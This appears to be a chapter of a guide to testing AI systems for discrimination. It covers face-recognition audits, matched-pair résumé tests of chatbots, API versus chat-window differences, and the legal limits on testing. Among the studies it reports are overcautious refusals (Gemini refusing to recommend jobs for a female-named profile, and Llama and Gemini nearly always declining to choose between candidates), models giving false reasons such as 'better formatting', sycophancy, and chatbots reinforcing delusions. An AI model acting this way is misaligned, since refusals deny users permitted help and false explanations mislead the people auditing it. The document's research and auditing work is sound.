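Correct answers are easier to establish when a system identifies something in a photograph. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested commercial programs from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that classify a face as male or female. Two existing collections of test faces were about 80% and 86% lighter-skinned, so a program could score well on them while doing badly on darker-skinned faces.

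They therefore built their own set from official photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. Three people labelled each face by gender and skin type, using a six-point scale from dermatology for skin type, and a dermatologist decided the final skin labels. The gender labels were based on names, titles such as "Mr" or "Ms", and appearance. They then divided the skin types into the three lighter and the three darker, and calculated each program's error rate for each of the four combinations of gender and skin group.

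| | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

Microsoft's overall error rate was 6.3%. Splitting by sex alone gave 10.7% for women and 2.6% for men, and splitting by skin type alone gave 12.9% for darker skin and 0.7% for lighter skin. Both splits understated the error rate for darker-skinned women, about one in five of whom got the wrong label. The African photographs tended to be lower quality, which might have explained the gap, so Buolamwini and Gebru repeated the comparison within South Africa and found a similar pattern.

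However, dividing a sample into subgroups quickly makes the groups small. Darker-skinned women made up about 270 of the 1,270 faces, enough to detect a difference of 20 percentage points but not one of 2. Ferrara (2026) warns in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* that comparing single figures with a fixed threshold produces false alarms in small groups and misses real disparities in large ones.

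All three companies had reduced their errors on darker-skinned women when researchers re-tested them. But classifying a face by gender is a different task from recognising whose face it is, and evidence on recognition came from larger tests. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) of NIST tested 189 recognition algorithms on about 18 million photographs. False positives, where an algorithm matches photographs of two different people, were often 10 to 100 times as common in some groups as in others. Many algorithms had the highest false positive rates for West African, East African and East Asian faces, although several algorithms from China did well on East Asian faces. False negatives, where an algorithm fails to match two photographs of the same person, varied much less between groups.

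The problem persisted in 2025, when the UK's National Physical Laboratory tested an algorithm that British police used to search their national database. At one setting, the false positive rate was 0.04% for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. Among Black people, the rate was 0.4% for men and 9.9% for women. Gender Shades had found the same kind of subgroup difference in a different task. NIST also found that some of the most accurate algorithms showed no detectable difference between groups in one kind of search, so large gaps are not inevitable.

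### Deciding who belongs to which group

Every measure above requires the tester to know which group each person or probe belongs to. Testers commonly determine this in three ways, which sometimes give different answers.

- People can *report* their own group. This is usually the best choice for comparing outcomes among real users, but some people decline to answer, and those who decline may differ from the rest.
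- The tester can *signal* a group in an invented probe, for example with a name. A signal may carry other information, such as social class, so the result describes the system's response to the whole signal.
- Someone can *infer* the group from a photograph, a surname or an address, as the labellers in Gender Shades did. Inference is cheap on a large scale, but it puts some people in the wrong group.

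The right measure of race depends on the question. When testing whether a model reacts to how an applicant appears on paper, the race that the name suggests matters, even if the applicant identifies differently. Measuring whether a bank's Black customers get fewer loans requires knowing how the customers themselves identify.

Signals also vary in strength. Castleman and colleagues compared names with explicit statements, such as an award from a professional association for members of one demographic group. They asked models to choose between equally qualified candidates and allowed them to decline, which was the correct response. Models generally declined less often when the signal was explicit. They wrongly preferred white men 14% of the time, compared with an average of 24% for other candidates. A tester looking only for discrimination against Black candidates or women would have missed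 this disparity.

Inferred group labels usually make a gap look smaller. If two groups of equal size have selection rates of 40% and 28%, and the tester mistakenly puts 10% of each group in the other, the first group's measured rate falls to 0.9 × 40 + 0.1 × 28 = 38.8% and the second's rises to 29.2%. The measured gap is then 9.6 points instead of 12. This holds only if the mistakes are unrelated to the decision. If most of the mistakes are successful Black applicants labeled as white, a gap that favors white applicants will look larger than it is.

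### Grading free text

When a chatbot gives medical or career advice, testers have to put each answer into a category before they can count it. They usually write a rubric that defines exactly what counts as wrong, then have people or another AI model apply it. A screening model that answers "pass" or "reject" doesn't need a grader, because its answers are already categories.

A grader that is less accurate for one group than another can make equal error rates look different. Suppose a chatbot answers 10% of each group's questions incorrectly, and the grader catches 90% of those errors in both groups. The grader also marks some correct answers as wrong, 5% for group A and 10% for group B, perhaps because it misreads the dialect of group B's questions. The measured error rates would then be 13.5% for group A and 18% for group B.

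- Group A: 0.9 × 10% + 0.05 × 90% = 13.5% marked wrong.
- Group B: 0.9 × 10% + 0.10 × 90% = 18% marked wrong.

The chatbot now seems to make a third more errors for group B, though its true error rates for the two groups are identical. A larger sample would only make the false gap look more certain.

The remedy is to have careful human graders re-mark a random sample of answers from each group, including answers that the original grader accepted. This gives the catch rate and the false-alarm rate, and the tester can then recover the true error rate:

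true rate = (measured rate − false-alarm rate) / (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

For group B this is (18 − 10) / (90 − 10), or 10%. Hiding the group from the grader also helps, although an answer may reveal it.

Testers need a separate rule for counting refusals. Webster describes a study by Gelling and colleagues, who asked several models to recommend jobs and sorted the answers by type of work. One model, Gemini, refused to recommend any job for a profile with a female name. If testers drop refusals as missing data, no women are left in Gemini's results, and the most obvious difference in treatment disappears.

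The reasons a model gives for a decision are a separate matter. Castleman and colleagues found that models sometimes justified choosing one of two equal candidates by citing "better formatting" when the two résumés were formatted similarly. A tester who graded only the explanation might have thought the choice reasonable.

### Checking that the system can do the job

A tool that ignores résumés and passes 30% of applicants at random would have the same selection and error rates for every group, apart from chance. A test that looks only for gaps between groups would not flag it, even though it rejects 70% of the qualified applicants in each group. Its flip share would be high, at 42%, but a tool that passed everyone would show no gaps and a flip share of zero.

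Real tools can fail in a similar way. In 2025, Webster tested free versions of eight AI products, 13 variants in all. He wrote one résumé for each of three jobs, in finance, human resources (HR) and fraud prevention, and asked for a rating from 1 to 100. He compared each résumé's ratings without a name to its ratings under 18 names that signalled Black, Hispanic or white men and women. Many variants showed some bias, but in no consistent direction. One version of Gemini rated the fraud prevention résumé 8 to 24 points lower for all six groups than without a name. The fast version of Grok showed no difference for any group on the finance and HR résumés, and only small differences on the fraud prevention résumé.

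Webster then submitted the nameless résumés for the wrong jobs. For the HR job, the fast version of ChatGPT gave the HR résumé 83, the fraud résumé 61 and the finance résumé 24. Grok gave them 92, 92 and 89. Grok appeared fair between groups at least partly because it gave nearly everyone a high score.

In another test, he applied for the finance job with two résumés from someone who had only worked in the service industry. One was well written. The other was full of financial terms used in silly ways, such as overhearing conversations about working capital. Grok gave the first résumé 15 and the second 92, while ChatGPT gave both low scores. Grok evidently wasn't scoring at random, since it gave a low score to the first résumé, which had nothing to do with finance, but it seems to have responded to vocabulary rather than experience.

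Three résumés are a small basis for judging a product, and the companies have since replaced most of these models. But Castleman and colleagues' larger study contains a similar case. On résumés based on real ones, Llama 3.3 70B declined to choose between equally qualified candidates 98% of the time, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so 100% of the time. When one candidate was clearly better, Gemini picked that candidate in 90% of pairs and Llama in only 43%. Llama declined to choose in nearly all the other pairs, so its apparent fairness towards equally qualified candidates was mostly a general tendency not to choose.

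Competence matters legally as well as practically. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, writes that under US civil rights law, the question for any screening device is whether it measures what the job requires. A model that can't tell an HR manager from a finance manager doesn't measure that, even if it treats applicants evenly.

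A tester can easily check basic competence by adding some probes with an obvious right answer, such as a nurse applying for an engineering job, and reporting how often the system gets them right alongside the fairness results. Passing shows only that the system can handle easy cases. The models Castleman and colleagues tested did much better when candidates differed by three qualifications than by one. GPT-4o mini, for example, picked the better candidate in 86% to 97% of the easier pairs and in 50% to 59% of the harder ones. For jobs that attract many similar applicants, the harder pairs are probably the more realistic test.

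## Getting access to the system

After choosing a measure, a tester has to decide how to reach the system. The access route determines which parts of the product the probes pass through, and so whether the results describe what users get. It also affects whether the tester needs permission. A company that sells API access expects to receive requests from software, but its terms may forbid using the same software to type into a chat window.

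### Four ways in

An API request reaches the model with relatively little added around it, and the tester decides what instructions to include and how random the answers should be. A chat window sends the probe through the whole deployed system, which sometimes includes a router that chooses which model answers. A simulated account adds a user history, which the tester must invent. A real user's account has a genuine history, but the tester can't hold it constant from one person to the next.

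| Access route | What it exercises | Tester's control | Scale and cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| API | The model, plus any filters on API traffic | High | Thousands of probes a day, cheaply |
| Chat window, new account | The product as a first-time user meets it | Low | Perhaps 1,000 probes a day; scripts break when the page changes |
| Simulated account | The product plus an invented history | Medium | Slow, because every account needs a history; often breaks the terms |
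| Real user's account | The product plus a real history | Lowest | A dozen or so questions per person, plus payment and privacy safeguards |

When an employer has built its screening tool on a commercial language model, a tester can query that model by API or apply through the employer's website. Querying the model misses whatever the employer has added. Applying through the website tests the whole tool, but it is slower, and some of the rejections may come from recruiters rather than software.

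Most testers choose the API because it is cheap and easy to automate. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) notes that OpenAI does not offer the ChatGPT web experience through an API, so the project used OpenAI's best API model instead. How good a substitute this is depends on how closely the API model's results match those of the web version.

### Comparing the API with the chat window

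Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, sent identical prompts through the API and the chatbot interface to seven systems: two versions of ChatGPT, three of Claude and two of Gemini. They used nine benchmarks, or standard sets of test questions. Seven covered knowledge and reasoning, one social stereotypes, and one sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter the user. They ran each question five times by each route between March and May 2026.

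They put much of their effort into ruling out other explanations for a difference. A company might route some accounts to a different version of the model, so they sent all requests from one network, used one subscription level per company and rotated between several new accounts. To prevent personalisation, they switched off memory and began each run with a clean browser profile. They disabled tools in ChatGPT and Claude. Gemini had no switch for web search, so they asked it in the prompt not to search, which is a weaker control. Their software held every session until all were ready, then submitted the prompts within seconds of each other, so that an update was unlikely to affect only one route.

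Accuracy was on average 3.4 percentage points higher through the API than in the chat window (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 5.6). All seven systems did worse in the chat window, by 1.9 to 4.6 points. Answers were also less stable there. The chance that two runs of the same question were both right or both wrong was 94.8% in the chat window, compared with 96.9% through the API.

The gap varied a lot around the average. It was about 12 points on the sycophancy benchmark but averaged only 2.4 on the other eight. Some individual results moved much further, or in the opposite direction.

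| Test and system | Score by API | Score in chat window |
|---|---|---|
| Stereotypes, GPT 5.3 Instant | 91.5% | 93.9% |
| Stereotypes, GPT 5.4 Thinking | 92.8% | 90.8% |
| Stereotypes, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7% | 84.0% |
| Sycophancy, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 72.6% | 44.2% |
| Common-sense puzzles, GPT 5.4 Thinking | 94.0% | 75.0% |

The sycophancy test paired original posts about personal disputes with versions rewritten to put the poster in the wrong. A system failed a pair if it took the poster's side both times. Claude Haiku failed 27% of pairs through the API and 56% in the chat window. On stereotypes, GPT 5.4 Thinking appeared less biased than the other ChatGPT model through the API but more biased in the chat window.

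These figures can't be applied directly to a matched-pair test. If a chat product passes 5 percentage points fewer applicants from every group than the bare model does, the selection-rate gap is the same for both. The gap changes only if the product's extra layers affect one group more than another, which overall accuracy scores don't measure. Lower stability affects the test more directly. If a screening model were as unstable as these systems, 1,000 pairs of *identical* résumés would produce about 31 discordant pairs through the API and 52 through the chat window.

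Wang, Baumann and colleagues then tried to make the API behave like the chat window for five systems by adding hidden instructions that had circulated publicly. This brought the stability of the answers close to the chat window's, but the typical accuracy gap barely changed. The gap widened sharply for GPT 5.3 Instant on a sentence-completion test, where it scored 91% in the chat window and 88% by API, but only 63% by API with the added instructions. The circulated text may have been incomplete or out of date, so the experiment tested what outsiders can reconstruct, not the real instructions.

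They also varied the randomness settings for four models on two benchmarks and found no significant difference in accuracy in any of the eight combinations. Changing how much the model reasoned before answering made a significant difference in one of eight combinations.

The main limitation is that the researchers could not confirm that the chat interface and the API used the same version of the model. They matched the name in the chat menu to the closest API name, but a company may run different versions under similar names. The cause of the gap is therefore hard to identify. This matters less to someone who only wants to know whether API results describe the product, because those results would be misleading whatever the cause.

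The paper is also inconsistent about whether the main runs of the stereotype test in the chat window used a new conversation for every question. This probably matters little, because a separate check on two systems, using a new conversation each time, gave nearly the same scores.

### Why a fixed correction won't work

A system may do better or worse in the chat window than through the API, depending on the behaviour being tested and the version of the model. Testers therefore can't use the API and apply the same adjustment to all their results.

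*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) compared the two routes in long conversations. A language model played a user with conspiratorial or delusional ideas, and ChatGPT replied to it for 20 turns. For the chat-window runs, research assistants copied each message across by hand. The study ran 14 conversations for each combination of model and route, 56 in all. Two assistants graded every reply for harmful behaviours, such as reinforcing a delusion, and helpful ones, such as suggesting outside help.

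GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the API as in the chat window, where it suggested outside help 40 times as often. GPT-5 behaved somewhat worse in the chat window, but the difference was smaller. OpenAI's documentation presents both API models as a way to evaluate what people use at chatgpt.com, so a tester would have had good reason to trust them as substitutes.

The API model also changed while keeping the same name. In August 2025 tests with the same 14 opening prompts, GPT-5 by API showed about ten times as much harmful as helpful behaviour. By October it showed more helpful than harmful behaviour. Fourteen conversations per combination is a small sample, and the two human graders agreed only moderately. But Kirgis and colleagues found that their main results held whichever grader they used.

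Medical questions produced a similar reversal. In *Challenges of Auditing*, Pu, Chang and colleagues (2026) put 50 patients' questions to two versions of ChatGPT, three times each through both the chat window and the API. GPT-5.3 asked the patient for more information in 76% of its chat-window answers and 54% of its API answers. For GPT-5.4, the figures were 52% and 77%. The medical content differed much less between routes. For GPT-5.3, the medical concepts mentioned overlapped by 65% between repeated answers by the same route and by 62% between answers by different routes. A tester who grades only the medical content may therefore get similar results through the API, but one who grades tone or follow-up questions could get the wrong answer.

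Some features, such as Health in ChatGPT, have no API version. This mode has its own health-specific training, but even when Pu and colleagues selected it by hand, it activated for only 42 of the 50 questions. The other eight were about somebody else's health, such as a relative's, so a tester studying advice to carers would have been testing a different product, perhaps without noticing.

*Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* (November 2026) reports that seven models gave less hostile answers to psychological questionnaires through the API than in the consumer chat window, although one might expect the chat window to have stronger safety restrictions.

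A sensible compromise is to run the full test through the API and repeat a random sample of it through the chat window in the same week. If the gap between groups is similar in both, the API results are probably a fair guide to the product. If it isn't, the tester should rely on the chat window results and report the discrepancy.

### What a user's history changes

Even in a chat window, a tester with a new account doesn't see what most people see, because chatbots may draw on saved memories, past conversations or search history. In *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025) asked 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users to paste 13 questions into their own accounts, then compared the answers with those the same models gave through the API. When asked to recommend five companies, the models included Tesla in 93% of API answers and 35% of answers from users' accounts.

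Answers can vary more without being discriminatory. In *Personalization Double Binds*, Wang, Beeghly and colleagues compared results by race and gender in what appears to be the same field study, and found that most differences between groups were small and not statistically significant. Both chatbots recommended different haircuts to men and women. Gemini also gave men and women significantly different suggestions for credit cards and neighbourhoods, which is more worrying because US law restricts discrimination in credit and housing. The paper also found preliminary evidence that the cards suggested to men had slightly higher annual fees.

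The researchers also tried a common shortcut, stating the user's identity in the prompt. When they added a sentence such as "Keep in mind that I am Black", GPT-4o mini recommended the film *Black Panther* to every Black user and to 6% of white users. Among the 400 real ChatGPT users, half of whom were Black, it recommended the film to one person. The shortcut shows how the model responds to people who announce their race in that way, but it gives a poor estimate of how differently the product treats its Black and white users.

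A user's conversation history can make other problems worse, and a test with a fresh account will then miss them. For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) collected two weeks of conversations from each of 38 people and gave the conversations to five models before asking for personal advice. With a short profile drawn from those conversations, Gemini 2.5 Pro became 45% more likely to side with the user, Claude Sonnet 4 33% and GPT 4.1 Mini 16%. GPT 5.1 did not change significantly. Llama 4 Scout became more agreeable even when the earlier conversation was synthetic and had nothing to do with the user.

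Personalisation is a *confounder* in a matched-pair test, meaning that it can change the answer independently of the characteristic being tested. If a tester sends Emily's résumé and then Lakisha's from one account with memory on, the first résumé may affect the system's answer to the second. Each probe therefore needs its own session with memory off, and the tester should randomise the order of the names in case something still carries over. Comparing real Black and white users creates a different problem, because their histories differ in many ways besides race.

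Testers can't rely on asking the chatbot what information it has about the user. In the field study, 39% of the ChatGPT users who had given their name in the settings got the reply that the chatbot did not know their name.

A person's chat history is private, so outsiders can see it only with that person's help. Bodo, Helberger and colleagues (2017), in *Tackling the Algorithmic Control Crisis*, describe a browser plug-in called Robin that records what volunteers see on approved types of website. Such a tool records personalised sessions that no API exposes, but it makes the tester responsible for other people's private data.

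### What the terms of service forbid

OpenAI's consumer terms forbid users from automatically extracting output, so a script that types probes into ChatGPT is likely to break them. Wang, Baumann and colleagues, who wrote such a script, warn that others may face legal or practical obstacles if they repeat the work. They sent at most 150 queries every three hours and paused for two hours whenever they hit a company's rate limit. At that pace, a test with 600 matched pairs takes 24 hours, and sending each probe five times takes five days.

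Other kinds of website also commonly ban automated collection. Urman and colleagues report that TikTok's terms allowed non-commercial scraping in 2021 but prohibited automated extraction for any purpose by the end of 2022. They think companies write broad bans mainly because a company loses nothing obvious by forbidding too much, whereas rules that separate researchers from competitors take work to write and enforce.

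Their own experience supports this. One large platform told one of them that automated collection was fine and at first agreed to say so in writing for a journal, but its legal department advised against it. A representative of another platform was interested in a study that had broken the platform's terms, and said the company did not object to researchers scraping but could not remove its ban on scraping.

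Still, testers can't count on such tolerance. Urman and colleagues report that Spotify threatened legal action against researchers who had revealed its early use of pirated music, and that Meta pressed the Berlin group AlgorithmWatch into ending a study of Instagram. Universities do not always help, since their lawyers and ethics committees have little to gain from approving risky research. Tenured professors can usually expect legal support from their employer, but junior researchers on short contracts often cannot, so they may avoid this kind of work.

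Losing an account is probably a more common risk than a lawsuit. In *Generative AI Has a Visual Plagiarism Problem* (2024), Gary Marcus and Reid Southen report that Midjourney, an image generator, banned Southen while he was testing whether it reproduced frames from films. A ban halfway through a test can leave the tester unable to finish collecting the sample.

### US computer-misuse law

For years, American testers also had to worry about prison under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), which makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation or to exceed authorised access. The digital-rights group EFF pointed out that if breaking a website's terms counted as exceeding authorised access, a researcher who registered under a false first name on a job site that required real names would commit a federal crime. Résumé experiments with invented applicants depend on registering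 under false names.

In 2016 Christian Sandvig, whose five designs for platform audits were described earlier, and several other researchers challenged the law in court, arguing that the threat of prosecution violated their right to free speech. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* in *Sandvig v. Barr* describes how some of them planned to test employment websites for race and gender discrimination by giving false information.

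In March 2020 the court ruled that merely breaking a consumer website's terms of service is not a crime under the CFAA, so it never decided the free-speech question. Judge John Bates, quoted in MLex's *Violating website terms of service isn't a crime, federal judge rules* (2020), reasoned that these terms do not give people adequate notice of what could send them to prison, and that treating the terms as criminal law would in effect let private companies define crimes.

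The ruling does not bind courts outside the District of Columbia, as the law firm ZwillGen (2020) noted. A website owner can still bring a civil lawsuit over a breach of its terms, according to the consultancy DisputeSoft. Sandvig has argued that even a case the researcher would win can cost too much to fight.

The Supreme Court took up the same law in 2021 in *Van Buren v. United States*. Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had taken money to search a police database. The court held by six votes to three that he had not exceeded authorised access, because he was entitled to use the database and had only used it for a forbidden purpose. The ruling helps a tester with a valid account who asks a chatbot questions its owner would rather not answer. The court compared access to a gate that is either up or down, but left open whether contracts, as well as technical barriers, count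 as gates. A tester who gets round a ban by opening another account has a weaker defence than one the company never excluded.

In May 2022 the US Justice Department told its prosecutors not to bring charges for good-faith security research. It also gave examples of conduct that does not by itself justify a federal charge, including creating fictional accounts on hiring, housing or rental websites, which is almost exactly what a discrimination test involves. However, the policy only guides federal prosecutors. States can still prosecute, companies can still sue, and a later administration can withdraw the policy. It also defines security research as looking for security flaws, so a bias test of a chatbot may not qualify.

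Copyright law raises a separate problem. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act prohibits people from bypassing technical locks on copyrighted works, including software, but the Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions every three years. In 2024 researchers asked for one that would cover testing generative AI for bias and other harms, and the Librarian refused. The Copyright Office reasoned that the obstacles they described, such as account bans, came from the companies' control of their own platforms rather than from the rule against bypassing locks.

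### Safe harbours

A *safe harbour* is a promise not to punish people who follow stated rules. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, called on AI companies to adopt two kinds. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would agree not to sue good-faith researchers. Under a technical one, it would agree not to suspend their accounts, or at least to offer a fair appeal. More than 300 people signed an open letter supporting the idea.

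The second promise matters because automated systems that detect misuse can't easily distinguish a researcher from an attacker. A tester who sends 500 prompts designed to produce racist output looks much like somebody who wants racist output. Longpre and colleagues suggested that companies could let independent bodies, such as universities, decide which researchers to protect, so that companies couldn't protect only friendly ones.

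Companies have mostly adopted the narrower version. OpenAI and Anthropic both publish policies that protect people who report security flaws in good faith, subject to conditions. These policies may not cover discrimination, since a model that rates Black applicants lower has no security flaw in the usual sense. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs vulnerability-reporting programmes for other firms, published a safe-harbour text specifically for AI research, but it protects testers only from companies that adopt it.

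Before starting, a tester should check whether the company's policy specifically mentions bias or safety research, whether it covers automated use of the chat window as well as the API, and whether it protects the tester's account. If the policy is unclear, asking the company in writing is worthwhile, although this also alerts the company to expect a test.

### The EU's right to data

Unlike the safe harbours, European Union law gives researchers a legal right to some data. Article 40 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms, applies to platforms and search engines that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and have been designated by the European Commission. Researchers, including those at non-profit groups, can obtain data already publicly accessible on the service. *Vetted researchers* can also request internal data through a national regulator, if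 they belong to a research organisation, are independent of commercial interests and can protect the data. The detailed rules for vetted access took effect on 29 October 2025.

The research must concern systemic risks in the EU. These include harm to fundamental rights, so research on discrimination qualifies. A company can ask the regulator to change a request if the company does not have the data or if releasing it would seriously endanger security or trade secrets.

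Article 40 covers an AI feature inside a designated service, such as the Grok chatbot on the social network X, but it doesn't cover a stand-alone chatbot unless the Commission designates it. OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search feature for the six months to September 2025, far above the threshold, and the Commission began to assess whether to designate it. An employer's screening model is far below the threshold and is unlikely ever to qualify.

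Even where the law applies, it gives researchers a right to data but not to run experiments. A researcher might obtain records of how a chatbot answered past questions, but Article 40 does not oblige the company to accept matched pairs. The public-data provision helps least with chatbots, because most conversations are private. Stanusch, Çetin and colleagues (2025) tested how chatbots handle questions about elections. In *DSA, AIA, and LLMs*, they complain that companies often obscure their moderation choices and limit outside access to the related data. When they repeated their tests on Microsoft's Copilot by hand, they found a lower rate of moderation in every language they tried.

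The Commission has begun to enforce the public-data provision. In October 2025 it reached the preliminary view that Meta and TikTok had made it too hard for researchers to get public data. That December it issued the first fine under the Act, €120 million against X, partly because X's terms barred eligible researchers from scraping and its procedures obstructed their access. In January 2026 it opened an investigation into how X handled the risks of deploying the chatbot Grok, but that case does not concern researchers' access to it.

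### Providers' reasons and testers' replies

Privacy is the companies' most serious reason for restricting access. In the best-known case, a University of Cambridge academic collected data on tens of millions of Facebook users through a personality quiz and passed it to the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica. In 2021 Facebook cited its privacy obligations to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) when it disabled the accounts of New York University researchers whose browser plug-in recorded the political adverts volunteers saw. An FTC official replied that those obligations did not prevent Facebook from making exceptions for good-faith research.

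The privacy argument is strong when a tester collects information about people who haven't agreed to it, such as a volunteer's friends, but weak when a tester sends invented résumés to a model, because no real person's data is involved.

Security is a better reason for limits on automated use. Companies have to stop people who create accounts in bulk or search for ways round safeguards. Advocates of a technical safe harbour acknowledge that testers can look the same. Registering testers in advance would help a company tell them apart, but it would also let the company give them better answers than ordinary users get.

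Companies also fear that competitors will scrape their products. Sandvig recalls one company comparing scraping for research to walking into a shop and digging a hole in the middle of it. He replies that audits place a negligible load on a large platform, unlike the older tests that took up landlords' and recruiters' time. The figures support his claim about load. Wang, Baumann and colleagues collected about 51,000 chat-window answers over eleven weeks, while ChatGPT's users send billions of prompts a day. Copying remains a concern, since a rival could use a similar number of answers to train its own model.

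Urman and colleagues largely support Sandvig but reject his view that a right to audit should be uncontroversial, arguing that he treats researchers as a uniform and benevolent group. Their objection is a good reason to require a data-handling plan as a condition of access, but a much weaker reason to refuse access.

Several of the researchers who compared access routes want companies to offer an API that behaves like the consumer product. Pu and colleagues think regulators should require companies that sell health chatbots to provide one that can recreate features such as memory and connected medical records. Such an API would remove most of the trade-off between scale and realism, but testers would have to trust the company's claim that it matches the consumer product. Wang, Baumann and colleagues cite a 2026 audit of Meta's and TikTok's research APIs as a sign that data supplied by a platform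 may not reflect what its users see. Testers would therefore still need to send some probes through the ordinary chat window.

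## Building matched tests for automated probing

Once testers have access to a system, they need matched pairs of inputs to send it. Apart from the signal being tested, these inputs should resemble what the system receives in ordinary use. Recent tests of hiring models have reached quite different conclusions, probably in large part because their designers chose different levels of realism.

### Choosing a decision and writing base cases

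Building a matched test starts with choosing a decision and posing it in the same form as the product does. A hiring tool might pass or reject applicants, score them, rank them or suggest a salary, and a test of one of these tasks is a poor guide to the others. For example, when Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) asked GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model from 2024, which applicants should get a phone interview, it passed women 1.85 percentage points more often than men (*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*). When Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) asked it to estimate salaries, its figures for men were about 1% higher than for women (*Before a Human Reads the Name*).

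The tester then needs *base cases*, the real or invented people whose details both members of a pair share. Résumés from real people are realistic but contain details about their owners, such as a college or a club, that may clash with the name the tester adds. Invented résumés avoid this but can be bland.

Base cases should also be neither too strong nor too weak, because a pair can be discordant only if the system might either accept or reject the candidate. Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Beyond the Name*, wrote 20 base résumés for professional jobs in Sydney. Each met all the essential criteria but only 80–90% of the desirable ones, so that not every résumé would pass. Most of the nine models they tested still shortlisted everybody, which left no differences to compare. It is worth piloting a few dozen base cases and adjusting them until the pass rate is close to the employer's own.

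Language models can write base cases cheaply, but a model asked for the résumé of a 58-year-old engineer may change the qualifications along with the age. In *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems*, Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues (2026) therefore use software that first writes a neutral résumé, then adds one signal in a separate step. Most of the team work for the staffing company ManpowerGroup, so they have a commercial interest in such tools, but the precaution is still sensible. They also recommend using one family of models to write the résumés and another to score them, in case a model gives higher scores to its own style. Finally, they recommend including some unqualified candidates, so that the test can detect when a signal wrongly helps a candidate.

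The demonstration used 100 base candidates, and one of the borderline warnings concerned the neutral version, which had no demographic signal. That warning cannot be evidence of discrimination. A tester who includes a neutral version learns how often the test raises alarms for reasons other than discrimination.

Before sending anything, the tester should use software to compare the two texts in each pair word for word. Keita and colleagues used an automatic check that rejected any difference outside the text they had inserted.

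### Changing one signal or several

Real applications reveal identity in several places at once. Keita and colleagues made 12 versions of each of 2,484 anonymised résumés, one for every combination of two genders and six racial or ethnic groups. The versions differed in the name and title, the pronouns, a line about affiliations and languages, and a few descriptive phrases. Female versions used adjectives such as "empathetic" and male versions used ones such as "decisive", because letters of recommendation tend to describe women and men that way. Five models estimated a salary for every version, once as an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior human-resources expert. In all ten combinations of model and role, the average estimate was 0.98% to 2.82% higher for the male versions.

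This result could mean that the models reacted to gender or to the adjectives. To find out which, the researchers took 300 of the résumés and gave some male names the female wording and some female names the male wording. They ran this test on four of the five models because OpenAI had retired the fifth.

| Model, as ordinary recruiter | Effect of male name, title and pronouns | Effect of male wording | Both together |
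|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.41% (not significant) | +1.03% | +0.62% |
| DeepSeek | +1.47% | +1.03% | +2.50% |
| Llama | +1.33% | +2.34% | +3.67% |
| Mistral | +1.19% | +2.48% | +3.67% |

The male wording raised the salary estimate in all eight combinations of model and role, and the male name, title and pronouns raised it in four. For GPT-4o-mini, the name had no clear effect, so its higher salaries for men don't really contradict its preference for women in the interview test. The higher salaries seem to come from the "decisive" male wording. This could still harm women if the people who write about them use the female wording.

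Changing several cues together makes the test more realistic, while changing only one shows which cue caused the difference. The crossed design does both, but it needs four versions of each base case instead of two.

A tester who signals identity by name also needs many names. If Lakisha is the only Black name used, the test measures how the model treats that name, not Black names in general. Keita and colleagues used between 670 and 1,452 different full names for each group, and no name appeared on more than 12 résumés.

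The model also has to detect the signal. Keita and colleagues asked four models to identify the group in 504 full versions. The models named the intended group in at least 98.5% of answers for Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic versions, but in 48% for Native American versions and 8% for white versions. Most of the other answers for those two groups were that the group could not be determined. Comparing Black and white versions in that study is therefore closer to comparing a candidate whose group the models can identify with one whose group they usually cannot.

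Chen and Xiao varied the strength of the signal. They removed names, gave every résumé the same statement about languages, and hinted at an ethnic background only through community activities and interests. All the models identified the background when the hints were explicit. With the faintest hints, the best model identified it 69% of the time and the worst 9%. If a test with weak signals finds no gap, the model may not have recognised the group, and the tester can check this by asking the model to identify the group in a separate session. The experiment also suggests that an employer cannot make applications anonymous just by deleting names and languages.

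### What a name signals besides race

Names carry other information too. Keita and colleagues cite research by Crabtree and colleagues showing that a name also signals education, income and citizenship. Names suggest age because they go in and out of fashion; an American called Dorothy is probably older than one called Madison. Names also differ in familiarity. A language model reads text in fragments called tokens, and a rare name often takes more tokens than a common one. This can itself affect the results, according to work by An and Rudinger that Keita and colleagues also cite.

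Critics can argue that a gap in interview offers between applicants named Emily and Lakisha reflects class or the unfamiliarity of the name rather than race. The cause hardly matters to an applicant named Lakisha, who loses the interview either way, but it matters a lot to anyone who wants to fix the model or claim that it treats all Black applicants worse, including those with names like Emily.

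Testers can deal with part of the objection by crossing the two signals. Suppose a tester collects four sets of names and finds these pass rates:

| | Names common in richer families | Names common in poorer families |
|---|---|---|
| White names | 50% | 46% |
| Black names | 48% | 44% |

The racial gap is 2 points within each class, and the class gap is 4 points within each race. A tester who compared only names associated with richer white people and names associated with poorer Black people would have measured a 6-point gap and attributed all of it to race.

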